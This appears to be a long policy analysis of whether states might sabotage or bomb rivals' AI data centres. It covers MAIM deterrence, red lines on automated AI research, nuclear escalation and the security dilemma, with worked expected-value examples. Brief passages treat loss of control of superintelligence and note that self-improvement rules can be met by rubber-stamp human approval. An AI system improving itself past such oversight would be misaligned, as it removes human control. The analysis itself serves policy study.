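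A government that agreed with Fearon that nuclear weapons would still protect it would belong in the second row. One that agreed with Barnett and Scher about the risk of extinction would be nearer the fourth, and might accept retaliation that would deter almost anyone else. The talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* warns that governments may be more tempted by pre-emptive war as they come to think AGI could bring a permanent advantage. It also calls talk of bombing data centres irresponsible.

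The attacker should also compare a strike with peaceful ways of reducing the danger. If negotiations had a 25 per cent chance of preventing the feared outcome and cost 1, they would be worth 0.25 × 30 − 1 = 6.5. The strike in the first row would then be better only if *C* were below 5.5.

### Would the United States back down after a Chinese attack?

Delaney estimated the probability that Chinese sabotage, or the threat of it, would slow AI development by at least six months. He assumes the United States is ahead and multiplies three probabilities.

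| What has to happen | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects that if the United States alone builds superintelligence, the Communist Party will fall or China will cease to be a great power | 70% |
| Given that fear, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| Given both, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

These figures imply about a 25 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) that China does serious damage and the United States backs down. They also imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China does serious damage and the United States refuses to back down. Some of those cases might end in war, while in others the United States might rebuild its data centres and continue.

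Delaney bases his second figure on the strong motive China would have, weighed against its fear of escalation and the difficulty of getting a government to take such an unfamiliar step. For the third, he argues that most Americans care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI. He also thinks a China frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI, which would make a settlement easier. But he notes that American hawks might treat any concession as weakness, and that Washington might think China was bluffing.

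The 60 per cent chance of backing down seems too high for an open missile attack on American soil. Governments rarely back down just after being bombed, and the United States did not after Pearl Harbor. The figure is more believable for cyberattacks followed by an offer that both sides slow down.

All three figures are one analyst's judgements. Lowering each by ten percentage points would make the result 15 per cent, and raising each by ten would make it 39 per cent. The figures also affect one another. Delaney points out that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, so a credible American promise to retaliate would lower the second figure as well as the third.

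### The CNAS report and the Chinese reply

The most public discussion of a strike on Chinese AI came after Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, published *Superpowers and AGI* in August 2026. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* gives the impression that he called for an attack.

Stokes's recommendations are more cautious. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, but doesn't predict when it will arrive. The scenario exercise on halting a Chinese AGI project is one of his nine recommendations. In the others, he urges Washington to open diplomatic channels on AI with China and US allies, track progress towards AGI, and prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

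TechRadar quotes Stokes as writing that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and that missiles and bombs would be "the final option" and carry the greatest risk of escalation. At an online event in September, he said agencies including the Defense Department should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures, but he has not recommended carrying out a strike now.

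The report's general argument makes a strike harder to justify. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically give either country geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and power and might fail. If he is right, *p* is lower than many advocates of drastic action assume. According to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, the report does not consider how China would probably respond to the bombing of its data centres. This omission is serious because the attacker cannot estimate *C* without some idea of the response. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington non-profit, warned that such strikes would "risk starting a shooting war between two nuclear armed powers".

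The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times called talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It noted that China and the United States are nuclear powers and said that what a strike would mean "needs no elaboration". This hints at nuclear escalation but stops short of a threat. An explicit threat would contradict China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. A newspaper article is not a statement of official policy, and this one left out the report's call for diplomacy. But it also argued that CNAS is close to the American government and that its most extreme ideas could become policy. If Chinese leaders agree, they may prepare for an American attack whether or not Washington plans one.

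### Could AI weaken nuclear retaliation?

An attacker would have less to fear from retaliation if AI could also help it destroy the rival's nuclear forces. pimpale imagines a state in the mid-2030s that uses AI to automate most weapons design and production. It could then afford enough satellites and sensors to find the rival's submarines and mobile launchers. Missiles fired from submarines near the rival's coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while the rival's leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a response. Interceptors would have to stop any missiles the rival could still launch. pimpale estimates that all this would take two to five years once a state had a large enough lead in AI.

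The biggest obstacle is a shortage of interceptors. pimpale puts the current American stock at 44, each with a 55 per cent chance of stopping a missile. China has more than 600 warheads. If ten Chinese missiles with one warhead each survived the attack, the United States could fire four interceptors at each. Each missile would have a 0.45⁴, or about 4 per cent, chance of getting through, and the chance that at least one did would be 34 per cent. If 20 survived, the United States could fire only two at each, and about four missiles would get through on average. These figures assume that the interceptors fail independently and that China uses no decoys, so the real defence would probably perform worse.

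pimpale suggests that AI could make missile defence cheap enough for a state to build thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in space. But even very capable AI would have to wait for people to run physical tests, and the rival could add missiles, decoys and tunnels while the system was under construction. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could eliminate nuclear retaliation. States can keep their nuclear command systems off outside networks, and he thinks dozens of warheads might survive an attempt to disable the whole arsenal.

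For now, the Pentagon appears to be moving away from this goal. According to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), Colby wants to emphasize "damage limitation" less, which means destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons to reduce the harm they could do. Neither the United States nor China can count on AI to protect it from nuclear retaliation within the next few years. Such protection is more plausible in the 2030s, but it depends on a long chain of speculative advances.

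The possibility that the leader could one day destroy the laggard's nuclear forces could affect decisions before then. The laggard would have more to fear from the leader's AI, and it may prefer to attack while its own nuclear threat still works. In the earlier example, raising *p* from 0.3 to 0.5 would increase the most retaliation the laggard would accept from 12 to 20. The leader would also have more to lose, because an attack on its AI would take away its best chance of protection from nuclear weapons, so it might threaten and carry out harsher retaliation.

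## Would the threat of sabotage deter a race to superintelligence?

The threat of retaliation might deter a state from attacking a rival's AI. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which the threat of such an attack would deter the rival from racing to superintelligence.

### The argument for MAIM

Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that a state with superintelligence would either dominate its rivals or lose control of the technology. Because either outcome would threaten a rival's survival, they argue, the rival would sabotage the project rather than wait. It could do so because frontier AI depends on large data centres, poorly protected networks and a fragile chip supply. A leading state that understood this would expect to lose its project before finishing it, and so would not start.

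Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", which they define as fully autonomous AI research and development, not research in which AI assists people. They think a recursion is the most plausible way for a small lead to become decisive, and also a plausible way to lose control of AI.

The threatened response is a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

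1. Espionage, to find out what the rival is doing.
2. Covert sabotage, such as quietly degrading a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including attacks on things unrelated to AI.

According to MIRI, escalating gradually gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether mild measures are enough before it tries dangerous ones.

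*Superintelligence Strategy* says MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, but *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the same authors, expects it to "become the default regime" as nations wake up to the possibility. The second claim is easier to defend because neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have told the other what kind of AI project it would sabotage.

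Hendrycks and his co-authors also recommend measures to keep the arrangement stable. States would tell each other which projects they consider threatening and how they would respond. They would build data centres far from cities and let rivals verify where their chips are and how they are used. They would avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways a rival could see as preparation for a bid for dominance.

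### Prediction and recommendation

The case for MAIM combines a prediction with a recommendation, and Delaney thinks several responses have confused the two. The prediction is that states will sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, or that the rival will hold back because it expects sabotage. The recommendation is that states should prepare for this situation and try to preserve it, because it is the safest path available.

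The prediction that states would use sabotage could be right even if the claim that mutual restraint would be best is wrong, and vice versa. If China sabotaged American AI and a nuclear war followed, the prediction would have come true with terrible results. A government might also agree that mutual restraint would be best but find that no state dared to enforce it.

Delaney compares three outcomes: MAIM leads to nuclear war, MAIM leads to a negotiated slowdown, or China does nothing and the United States builds superintelligence alone. Someone who thinks AI will be nearly impossible to make safe without a long pause might accept some risk of escalation to get one, while someone who expects a nuclear war to cause a nuclear winter would put avoiding war first. People also disagree about how much worse, or better, a future shared with China would be than one the United States dominated.

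The recommendation would require states to leave their own AI open to attack. A supporter of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, suggests that states might agree to keep their compute centralised and not to harden it against attack. A state could also threaten to sabotage a rival's large underground data centre before it was finished. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should oppose SL5, the highest level on RAND's security scale, so that rivals can see into AI projects and cyberattacks remain effective. But weaker security would also make AI easier to steal, and Hendrycks and his co-authors want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

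### Prevention instead of punishment

MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction in when the threatened attack comes and what it is meant to do.

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A project that looks likely to produce dominance |
| When the response comes | After the harmful act | Before it is complete |
| What the response does | Punishes the attacker | Stops or slows the project |
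| What has to survive | The victim's nuclear weapons | The rival's vulnerability to sabotage |

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. He argues that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to get away with a first strike, whereas MAIM would make a first strike part of each side's standing policy.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the difference mathematically. In a nuclear standoff, a state gains by striking first only if:

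*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*

Here *V* is the value of a successful strike, *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, *D* is the damage if the strike fails, and *I* is the cost of acting. If *D* is 100, *I* is 1 and the strike has an even chance of success, *V* must exceed 102 for the strike to be worthwhile. If the chance is 10 per cent, *V* must exceed 910. A reliable second-strike capability therefore makes waiting the better choice.

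But the formula assumes that a state that waits loses nothing. The paper argues that this is false in a race to AGI, because the winner either dominates the loser or loses control of its AGI and ruins them both. Suppose waiting has an expected loss of 60. Acting with an even chance of success has an expected loss of 51, even if success brings no gain, so acting is better. The paper applies this reasoning to the decision to race, but the same reasoning applies to a laggard deciding whether to sabotage the leader. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect the loser, the expected loss from waiting is much smaller and the case for acting is weaker.

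Hendrycks and Khoja reject criticisms that judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence, and compare it instead to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison supports their prediction that states would sabotage rivals' AI projects more than their claim that the threat of sabotage would deter a race. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's programme, but only after years of threats had failed to stop it.

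### Drawing a red line

AI development has no moment as easy to recognise as a nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney warn that a leader could use "salami slicing", advancing in steps too small for any one to justify an attack. MIRI adds that AI abilities tend to improve together. A model that is better at writing software will probably be better at AI research too, so a rival could hardly forbid one and allow the other. Developers can also improve a finished model with further training or better tools, so a model that was below a rival's red line when they tested it could cross it months later.

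Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion can serve as a red line, and that a threat can work without a precise red line. They cite the vague American threat of a nuclear response to destructive cyberattacks, and note that no one has taken down the American grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has announced exactly when NATO would shoot one down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would.

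The grid example is weaker than it looks. If Krejsa is right that Chinese operatives have already broken into the grid, the vague American threat did not stop them from preparing to turn off the power, though it may have stopped them from doing it. With AI, the preparations are much of the danger, because a leader that has automated nearly all its research could soon complete a recursion.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip production or at the concentration of compute in data centres. A rival could watch these more easily and would have more time to respond. But the world would also have to wait for some of the benefits of advanced AI.

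### Seeing what the rival is doing

Even a clear line is useless if rivals cannot tell when the leader crosses it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that MAIM relies too much on counting chips and data centres. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data could matter just as much, but satellites cannot photograph them. He also expects leaders to spread misinformation that makes their projects look less advanced.

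Secrecy inside companies may make this worse. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected that companies or governments would increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. The sample is small, and 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part, but the participants gave plausible reasons. Selling such a system would help a company's competitors and use up chips that the company could put into its own research.

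A rival could miss a real recursion or attack a harmless project. Suppose the leader has a 5 per cent chance of starting a recursion in a given year, and the rival's intelligence agencies would detect it 90 per cent of the time but would also raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of years without one. They would then give a correct warning in 4.5 per cent of years and a false one in 9.5 per cent, so about two warnings in three would be false.

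The two sides may also interpret the same facts differently. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles. Each side could then enter a war believing it had a good chance of winning.

To reduce these errors, Hendrycks and Khoja want inspections and other transparency measures, and they say the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept them. MIRI considers this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it cannot see, and it would need the inspections to see it. The state could instead threaten to attack something unrelated to AI unless the rival opened its data centres, but MIRI finds no precedent for this. Spying could provide some information without the rival's consent. However, Arnold points out that an intruder who monitors a project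 can also steal from it, so the developer has good reason to treat any spying as an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that a frightened state could attack by mistake even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But a standing policy of sabotage could make a state more likely to act on a mistaken fear, unless the policy also gave leaders better information.

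### Would a government carry out the threat?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) was one of the first criticisms of MAIM. One of its objections, as Mazarr later summarised it, is that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is truer of China than of the United States.

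The leader can also threaten the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney think China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, in which case its threat to bomb data centres would not be believable. The supporter who commented on their article concedes that a leader could get much of the protection of a bunker by threatening all-out retaliation for any sabotage. He calls this "effective hardening" and considers it plausible but destabilising.

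The threat is much more credible at lower levels of escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and that military hackers already prepare attacks on it. Neither would need much persuading to target AI projects too. They expect attitudes to more drastic action to change as governments grasp what is at stake, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also regard sabotage as self-defence against a state seeking total dominance, although most lawyers would not accept that argument for an attack in peacetime.

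They add that MAIM doesn't require the victim to know who attacked it, because the risk of sabotage can deter a developer whoever carries it out. But they also want an attack to serve as an early warning, and an anonymous attack could not do that.

### Can delay deter?

Sabotage would probably set a project back by months or a few years. A MIRI essay reports that in two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI. Both sides slowed down, but the essay's author had never seen even unrestricted cyberwar or missile strikes stop AI development altogether. This is weak evidence about what governments would do, because the players risked nothing real, but it is consistent with the estimates of delay.

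Rehman and colleagues make a more basic objection. A state that gives up its project because of the threat loses about as much as it would if the rival carried out the threat, so it might as well race and hope that the sabotage fails.

Suppose that reaching superintelligence first is worth 100 to the leader and that sabotage has a 90 per cent chance of preventing it. Giving up is worth 0. If a failed attempt leaves the leader no worse off than giving up, racing is worth 10 on average, so the leader races. To deter the leader, the rival would have to impose extra harm of more than about 11 whenever the sabotage succeeded. If the sabotage had only a 50 per cent chance of success, the extra harm would have to exceed 100.

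MIRI concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on broader punishment, which is more dangerous than only stopping the project. But extra punishment may be unnecessary if the rival also agrees to stop. A joint halt would avoid both the rival's superintelligence and the danger that either side loses control, which might make it worth 15 to the leader, compared with 10 for a race. The threat is therefore more likely to work when the rival offers restraint in return.

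Hendrycks and Khoja claim that MAIM would be useful even if it failed to deter a state from racing. The state would have to spend money protecting its project, and might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it also refused to negotiate, other states would learn how determined it was. These are real benefits, but they would slow the race rather than deter it.

### Is there time to decide?

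MIRI notes that a recursion might move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which they think is plenty of time.

Climbing the ladder takes some of that time. Suppose China needs two months to confirm that a recursion has begun, two more to see whether covert sabotage has worked, and another to judge an open cyberattack. It would not have to decide about missiles until the sixth month. China can climb slowly and negotiate at each rung if the recursion takes two years, but if it takes three months, the leader will have finished while China is still waiting for the results of its covert sabotage.

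China could skip the lower rungs of escalation or let its military act without waiting for approval, but either would leave less time to discover a false alarm. Mazarr adds that the leading state might be able to block an attack if it reached superintelligence first. A rival that expected this would have to act while its evidence was still poor.

The threat may also weaken over time. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that any deterrence regime would be temporary, because hardware and algorithms are likely to keep improving. Hendrycks and Khoja partly agree. They hope MAIM will prevent a dangerous race for some years, until states can reach a more verifiable agreement.

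### The case for resilience instead

Mazarr now proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI and would watch each other's progress closely. Each would also try to stay roughly level with the other and prepare its society for AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological weapons and accidents. He wants AI infrastructure hidden, dispersed and hardened, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors want to keep it vulnerable.

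The disagreement depends largely on how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small advances, spread unevenly across fields, with new discoveries taking years to test and manufacture. In his view, no single moment would give one state absolute power, so none would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think that automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. If they are right, a promise not to attack would be least reliable when it mattered most, because the state that was behind would believe its survival was at stake.

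*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience. It recommends that the United States make its AI harder to disrupt and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the race takes. Unlike a promise, these measures do not depend on trusting China. They would do less to protect against a state losing control of its own superintelligence, which MAIM also aims to prevent.

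### A worked case: automating research in small steps

In a hypothetical race, an American developer gives AI a growing share of its research, five percentage points at a time, and China wants to stop the developer before it reaches full automation. Field and colleagues found that most of their interviewees expected a similar progression, from tools that help researchers to systems that carry out whole research cycles.

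If AI completes its share of the work almost instantly, research takes only as long as the remaining human work, so it runs at 1 / (1 − *a*) times its original speed, where *a* is the share done by AI.

| Share of research done by AI | Speed compared with no AI | Gain from the last five-point step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 10% |
| 80% | 5 times | 25% |
| 90% | 10 times | 50% |
| 95% | 20 times | 100% |

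The real gains would be smaller, because experiments take time and need chips. But the table shows why small steps are hard to police. Going from 90 to 95 per cent automation doubles the speed of research, yet from outside it might look the same as going from 45 to 50. A red line at full automation would also leave the developer free to work at up to 20 times its original speed.

China could draw its line in several other places.

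| Possible line | What China would have to observe | How the developer could stay below it |
|---|---|---|
| A human approves every new model | Who makes decisions inside the company | Have one engineer approve everything |
| At most 10,000 AI agents do research | What the company's chips are running | Run 9,900 faster agents |
| No model exceeds a set score on AI research tasks | Tests of unreleased models | Improve the model's tools after the test |
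| The company uses no more than a set number of chips | Its data centres' power and cooling, and whose chips they hold | Move chips from customers to research |

The line on human approval resembles one in a declaration from Beijing, quoted by Field and colleagues, that no AI system should improve itself "without explicit human approval". An engineer could meet that requirement by approving every proposal without reading it.

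The limit on chips is the easiest to monitor, but it would not restrict research for long. If customers use 37 of the developer's 100 units of compute, the developer could move 30 of those to research and increase its research compute from 63 units to 93, or by 48 per cent, without a new building. If algorithms kept improving at their historical rate, the same chips could also do 2.8 times as much after a year. China would have to keep lowering the limit and demand that the developer switch off chips it already had.

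China might do better to keep its exact line secret. Going from 45 to 95 per cent takes ten steps. If the developer thinks each step has an independent 10 per cent chance of provoking serious sabotage, the chance of provoking it at least once is 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A developer that considered the whole path in advance might never start. But for one that had already reached 90 per cent unharmed, the next step would double its speed and carry only a 10 per cent risk. It might also have concluded by then that China was bluffing.

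China could penalize the developer as it advanced by responding to each step with a little sabotage. China would need a source inside the company who could report each step within weeks.

### Which conditions hold today?

MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Here is how each applies, as of late 2026, to a threat by China or the United States to sabotage the other's AI.

| Condition | Does it hold? |
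|---|---|
| The leader cannot reach superintelligence without crossing the line | Doubtful, unless the line is drawn very early |
| The rival can monitor the line | For large data centres, but much less for what happens inside them |
| The rival has communicated the line clearly | No |
| The rival can carry out the threat | It could disrupt a project, but might not stop it |
| The rival is willing to carry out the threat | Plausible for cyberattacks, doubtful for missiles |
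| The threatened cost exceeds the gain from racing | Probably not, if the leader thinks superintelligence would be decisive |
| The leader responds to costs and benefits | Broadly yes |

The two governments could fix the third condition fairly quickly by telling each other what they would treat as a bid for dominance. Monitoring is much harder to fix, because it requires companies and governments to reveal research they have strong reasons to hide.

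The lack of open sabotage so far is weak evidence about whether MAIM works. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and Mazarr reports that most Chinese experts see the competition as gradual. A government that doesn't think it is about to lose has little reason to threaten an attack. For now, espionage and covert cyberattacks are the most credible parts of MAIM, and they are unlikely to deter a frontrunner that believes superintelligence is within reach.

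## Would building the capability speed up the race or make a crisis more dangerous?

A state might build the ability to disable a rival's AI without intending to use it. The rival would still have to plan for an attack, and its precautions could alarm the first state.

### The security dilemma

The steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe, a problem political scientists call the security dilemma. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that its severity depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether states can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence. The danger is greatest when attack is easier and the preparations look alike. When defence is easier and the preparations look different, states can make themselves safer without alarming others.

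Data centres are easier to attack than to defend, at least for a state whose weapons can reach them. Preparations to attack them are also hard to interpret. The United States already owns most of the bombers and cruise missiles it would use against Chinese data centres, bought for other purposes. It would mainly have to add war plans, access to Chinese networks and intelligence about the sites, and it would keep all of these secret. China would have to guess from hints, such as the scenario exercise that CNAS recommended, and might well assume the worst. A rival's compute is just as ambiguous, because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions, train a new model or help plan a military campaign.

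A better strike capability could also push the target to build more compute. If the target wants *R* units to survive an attack that destroys a share *f* of its stock, it needs *R* / (1 − *f*) units beforehand. To keep 40 units after losing 60 per cent, it needs 100. If the rival's weapons improve enough to destroy 80 per cent, it needs 200, and at 90 per cent it needs 400. The target would not leave the extra chips idle, so the rival would see 200 or 400 working units and could not tell how many were bought to replace losses in an attack. The rival might then build more of its own. This pressure would add little where companies already buy every chip they can get, but it would matter more once governments were paying for the chips.

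### How the target might respond

Spreading compute over more sites, or protecting existing sites, makes an attack less rewarding without making the target's AI more capable. The United Arab Emirates plans to do both, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on six unnamed sources. The original plan was a single 5-gigawatt campus covering 26 square kilometres of Abu Dhabi, but officials began to revise it soon after Iran started firing at the Gulf states. They now expect to build a network of data centres across the country, some underground, with interceptors and jamming equipment against drones and missiles. They are also considering putting the most sensitive data, including the armed forces' data, inside mountains.

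The one-gigawatt first phase is going ahead at the original site, near an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran has attacked. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned, and Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the project's cost or timing. None of the reported changes would reduce the planned 5 gigawatts. The Emirati plans are good evidence that owners will disperse and harden their data centers once they take a threat seriously. They are much weaker evidence about how the United States and China would treat each other, because the Emirates were reacting to missiles that had already landed and are not racing Iran to superintelligence.

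Protection may also work less well than states expect. Brookings doubts that hardening would reliably stop sustained swarms of cheap drones or attacks on the power supply. And people who want the threat of sabotage to restrain AI development would call dispersal and hardening destabilising. Barnett and Scher think a regime based on that threat stays stable only if states can see into each other's projects and readily sabotage them, which these measures would make harder.

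Hiding compute is worse for the balance than either. A rival that can see 60 units of compute and suspects there are more may plan for 150, even if the owner has only 80. The rival also can't tell whether the owner is hiding chips to protect them or to make a secret bid for superintelligence.

Stockpiling spare chips in warehouses would speed up recovery, but it raises some of the same suspicions. It is also expensive, because the reserve soon becomes a small share of the country's compute as new chips are added. If a country's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a reserve equal to 10 per cent of its stock today will equal only 4 per cent in a year.

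A government could instead take over the leading AI projects, which would let it protect them better and pool their chips after an attack. This is probably the response most likely to speed up the race, because the rival would then face a national programme instead of several companies with customers to serve. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high if the American government runs such a programme to gain control of AI worldwide, and as medium if private companies carry on much as they do today.

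The target could also build the means to strike back at the rival's data centres. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Ukraine did this on a small scale in October, when it attacked Yandex in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian sites. This did not stop Russia, whose drones hit the Dnipro data centre in December. But the two countries were already fighting a full-scale war, so neither was showing much restraint. The threat of retaliation might do more to discourage a first attack in peacetime.

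An attacker would most like the target to slow down, but there is little sign that pressure on compute achieves this. On 16 November the American Commerce Department tightened its limits on chips for China, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy under licence, because it was trying to develop its own, and that it was probably many years behind. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Export controls are much milder than bombs, but China has shown no sign of giving up in response to them.

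### When power is shifting

The security dilemma is about fear of what a rival intends, but two states can also go to war when each understands the other's intentions. Powell (2006) explained in *War as a Commitment Problem* that when power is shifting quickly, the rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, so the declining state may prefer to fight while it still has a chance.

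Suppose two states are dividing something worth 10 today and 90 in the future. The declining state has a 50 per cent chance of winning all of it in a war now and would lose 10 by fighting, so war is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to it. If it waits, its chance of winning falls to 20 per cent, and a later deal will give it about 18. Even if the rising state gave it all 10 today, the declining state would get only 28 in total, so it attacks. If its chance of winning fell only to 40 per cent, the same offer would be worth 46 and it would accept. Peace is possible in this example as long as the declining state's chance of winning stays above about 33 per cent.

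In the race for AI, the state that is behind is the declining state. The leader could offer it trade, technology or a share of the profits, but could not easily prove that it would not use superintelligence to dominate. *Against racing to AGI* considers preventive war particularly plausible when a state will not or cannot make such a promise credible. The trailing state's incentive to attack also depends heavily on how much power would shift. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect the loser, the trailing state could still insist on some minimum terms later, so it has much less reason to attack now.

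The target's precautions can themselves shift power. If they cut the share of the leader's compute that a laggard could disable from half this year to a tenth in three years, the laggard loses a source of influence even if the leader's models do not improve.

### Does either side gain by shooting first?

Schelling (1960) described a different route to war, the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, in *The Strategy of Conflict*. In his example, an armed homeowner goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would rather the burglar left quietly. But each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to, or because he fears that the other expects him to shoot. Two nuclear powers could be in the same position if whichever fired first could destroy most of the other's missiles.

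Suppose a state expects to lose *A* if it strikes first, *B* if the rival strikes first, and nothing if neither does. If it puts the chance that the rival is about to attack at *r*, it does better to strike first when *r* × *B* > *A*.

| Situation | *A* | *B* | The state strikes first if *r* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable nuclear forces | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Data centres separate from the fighting | 55 | 60 | 92% |
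| Data centres that direct the rival's attack | 30 | 60 | 50% |

In the first row, striking first destroys many of the missiles that would otherwise land on the attacker, so *A* is far below *B*. The second row is the usual case for compute. Bombing a rival's data centres does not stop its missiles or hackers from attacking the attacker's own data centres in return. The attacker loses nearly as much as if it had waited, so fear of an attack gives it little reason to strike first. Schelling's logic therefore applies only weakly when compute is not the means of retaliation.

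The pressure to strike first is stronger if the rival's compute directs its weapons. In the third row, the rival runs AI agents that carry out cyberattacks or guide drone swarms, so destroying the chips they run on protects the attacker. Cyberattacks can create similar pressure even without AI agents. A state that expects its rival to close off its networks on the first day of a war may want to use its access to them before then, whatever it thinks the rival is planning.

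AI that could help find submarines and mobile missiles would link a struggle over compute directly to nuclear forces. Miles Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. A mistaken belief could have the same effect.

### Acting before protection improves

A state may also hurry to strike because its chance of success is falling. As before, a strike is worthwhile if *s* × *p* × *L* exceeds *C*, where *s* is the strike's chance of preventing the feared outcome, *p* is the chance of that outcome, *L* is the loss it would bring and *C* is the expected loss from retaliation. The table keeps *L* at 100 and assumes *C* is 9.

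| When the attacker strikes | *s* | *p* | *C* must be below | Result if *C* is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.4 | 0.3 | 12 | Gain of 3 |
| After the target improves its protection | 0.2 | 0.3 | 6 | Loss of 3 |
| After better protection, with stronger evidence of danger | 0.2 | 0.6 | 12 | Gain of 3 |

If the attacker expects protection to improve and nothing else to change, it prefers to strike now, because a strike will soon be worthless. If it also expects to learn that the danger is twice as great, a strike will be worth as much later as it is now, so the pressure to hurry disappears.

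A real government would not know what it was going to learn. Suppose it expects to find out either that *p* is 0.6 or that there is no danger, with equal probability. If *s* stays at 0.4, waiting is worth 0.5 × (24 − 9) = 7.5, compared with 3 for striking now. Waiting also has a 50% chance of avoiding an unnecessary war. If *s* falls to 0.2 in the meantime, waiting is worth only 1.5, and the government does better to strike before it knows whether the danger is real. The two options are worth the same if *s* falls to 0.25.

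How quickly a target protects itself therefore matters, as well as how much protection it ends up with. Copying the weights to a safe place takes hours and gives the attacker almost no warning, but moving a campus into a mountain over five years gives the attacker all that time to act. Protection is safest when the owner builds it in from the start, long before anyone is thinking of attacking.

Sarah Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would help. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI in which states are unsure of each other's abilities and intentions, so a quick and open race might be safer. Brundage answers that speed is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. The table partly supports both views. A long period of uncertainty gives a frightened state more chances to attack, but also more time to find out that the danger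 was exaggerated. However, a strike capability makes the openness in Kreps's argument less likely, because a developer that revealed its progress would be telling the rival when to attack.

### Sites with several kinds of user

When civilians, soldiers and researchers share a data centre, an attacker cannot hit only one of them. Ukraine's strikes on Yandex, for instance, disrupted AI supercomputers and everyday online services.

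Misunderstanding is the greater danger between nuclear powers. If an attacker strikes five sites that might host a training run, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of also supporting military command, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. The victim would see its command systems failing and could not know that the attacker wanted only to stop the training run. *Escalation through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) describes this risk for satellites and radars that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An attacker might destroy them to win a conventional battle, and the victim might think the attacker was preparing a nuclear strike. An attack on a cloud region that carries military traffic could lead to the same mistake, and the region's owner might not tell anyone which buildings carry that traffic.

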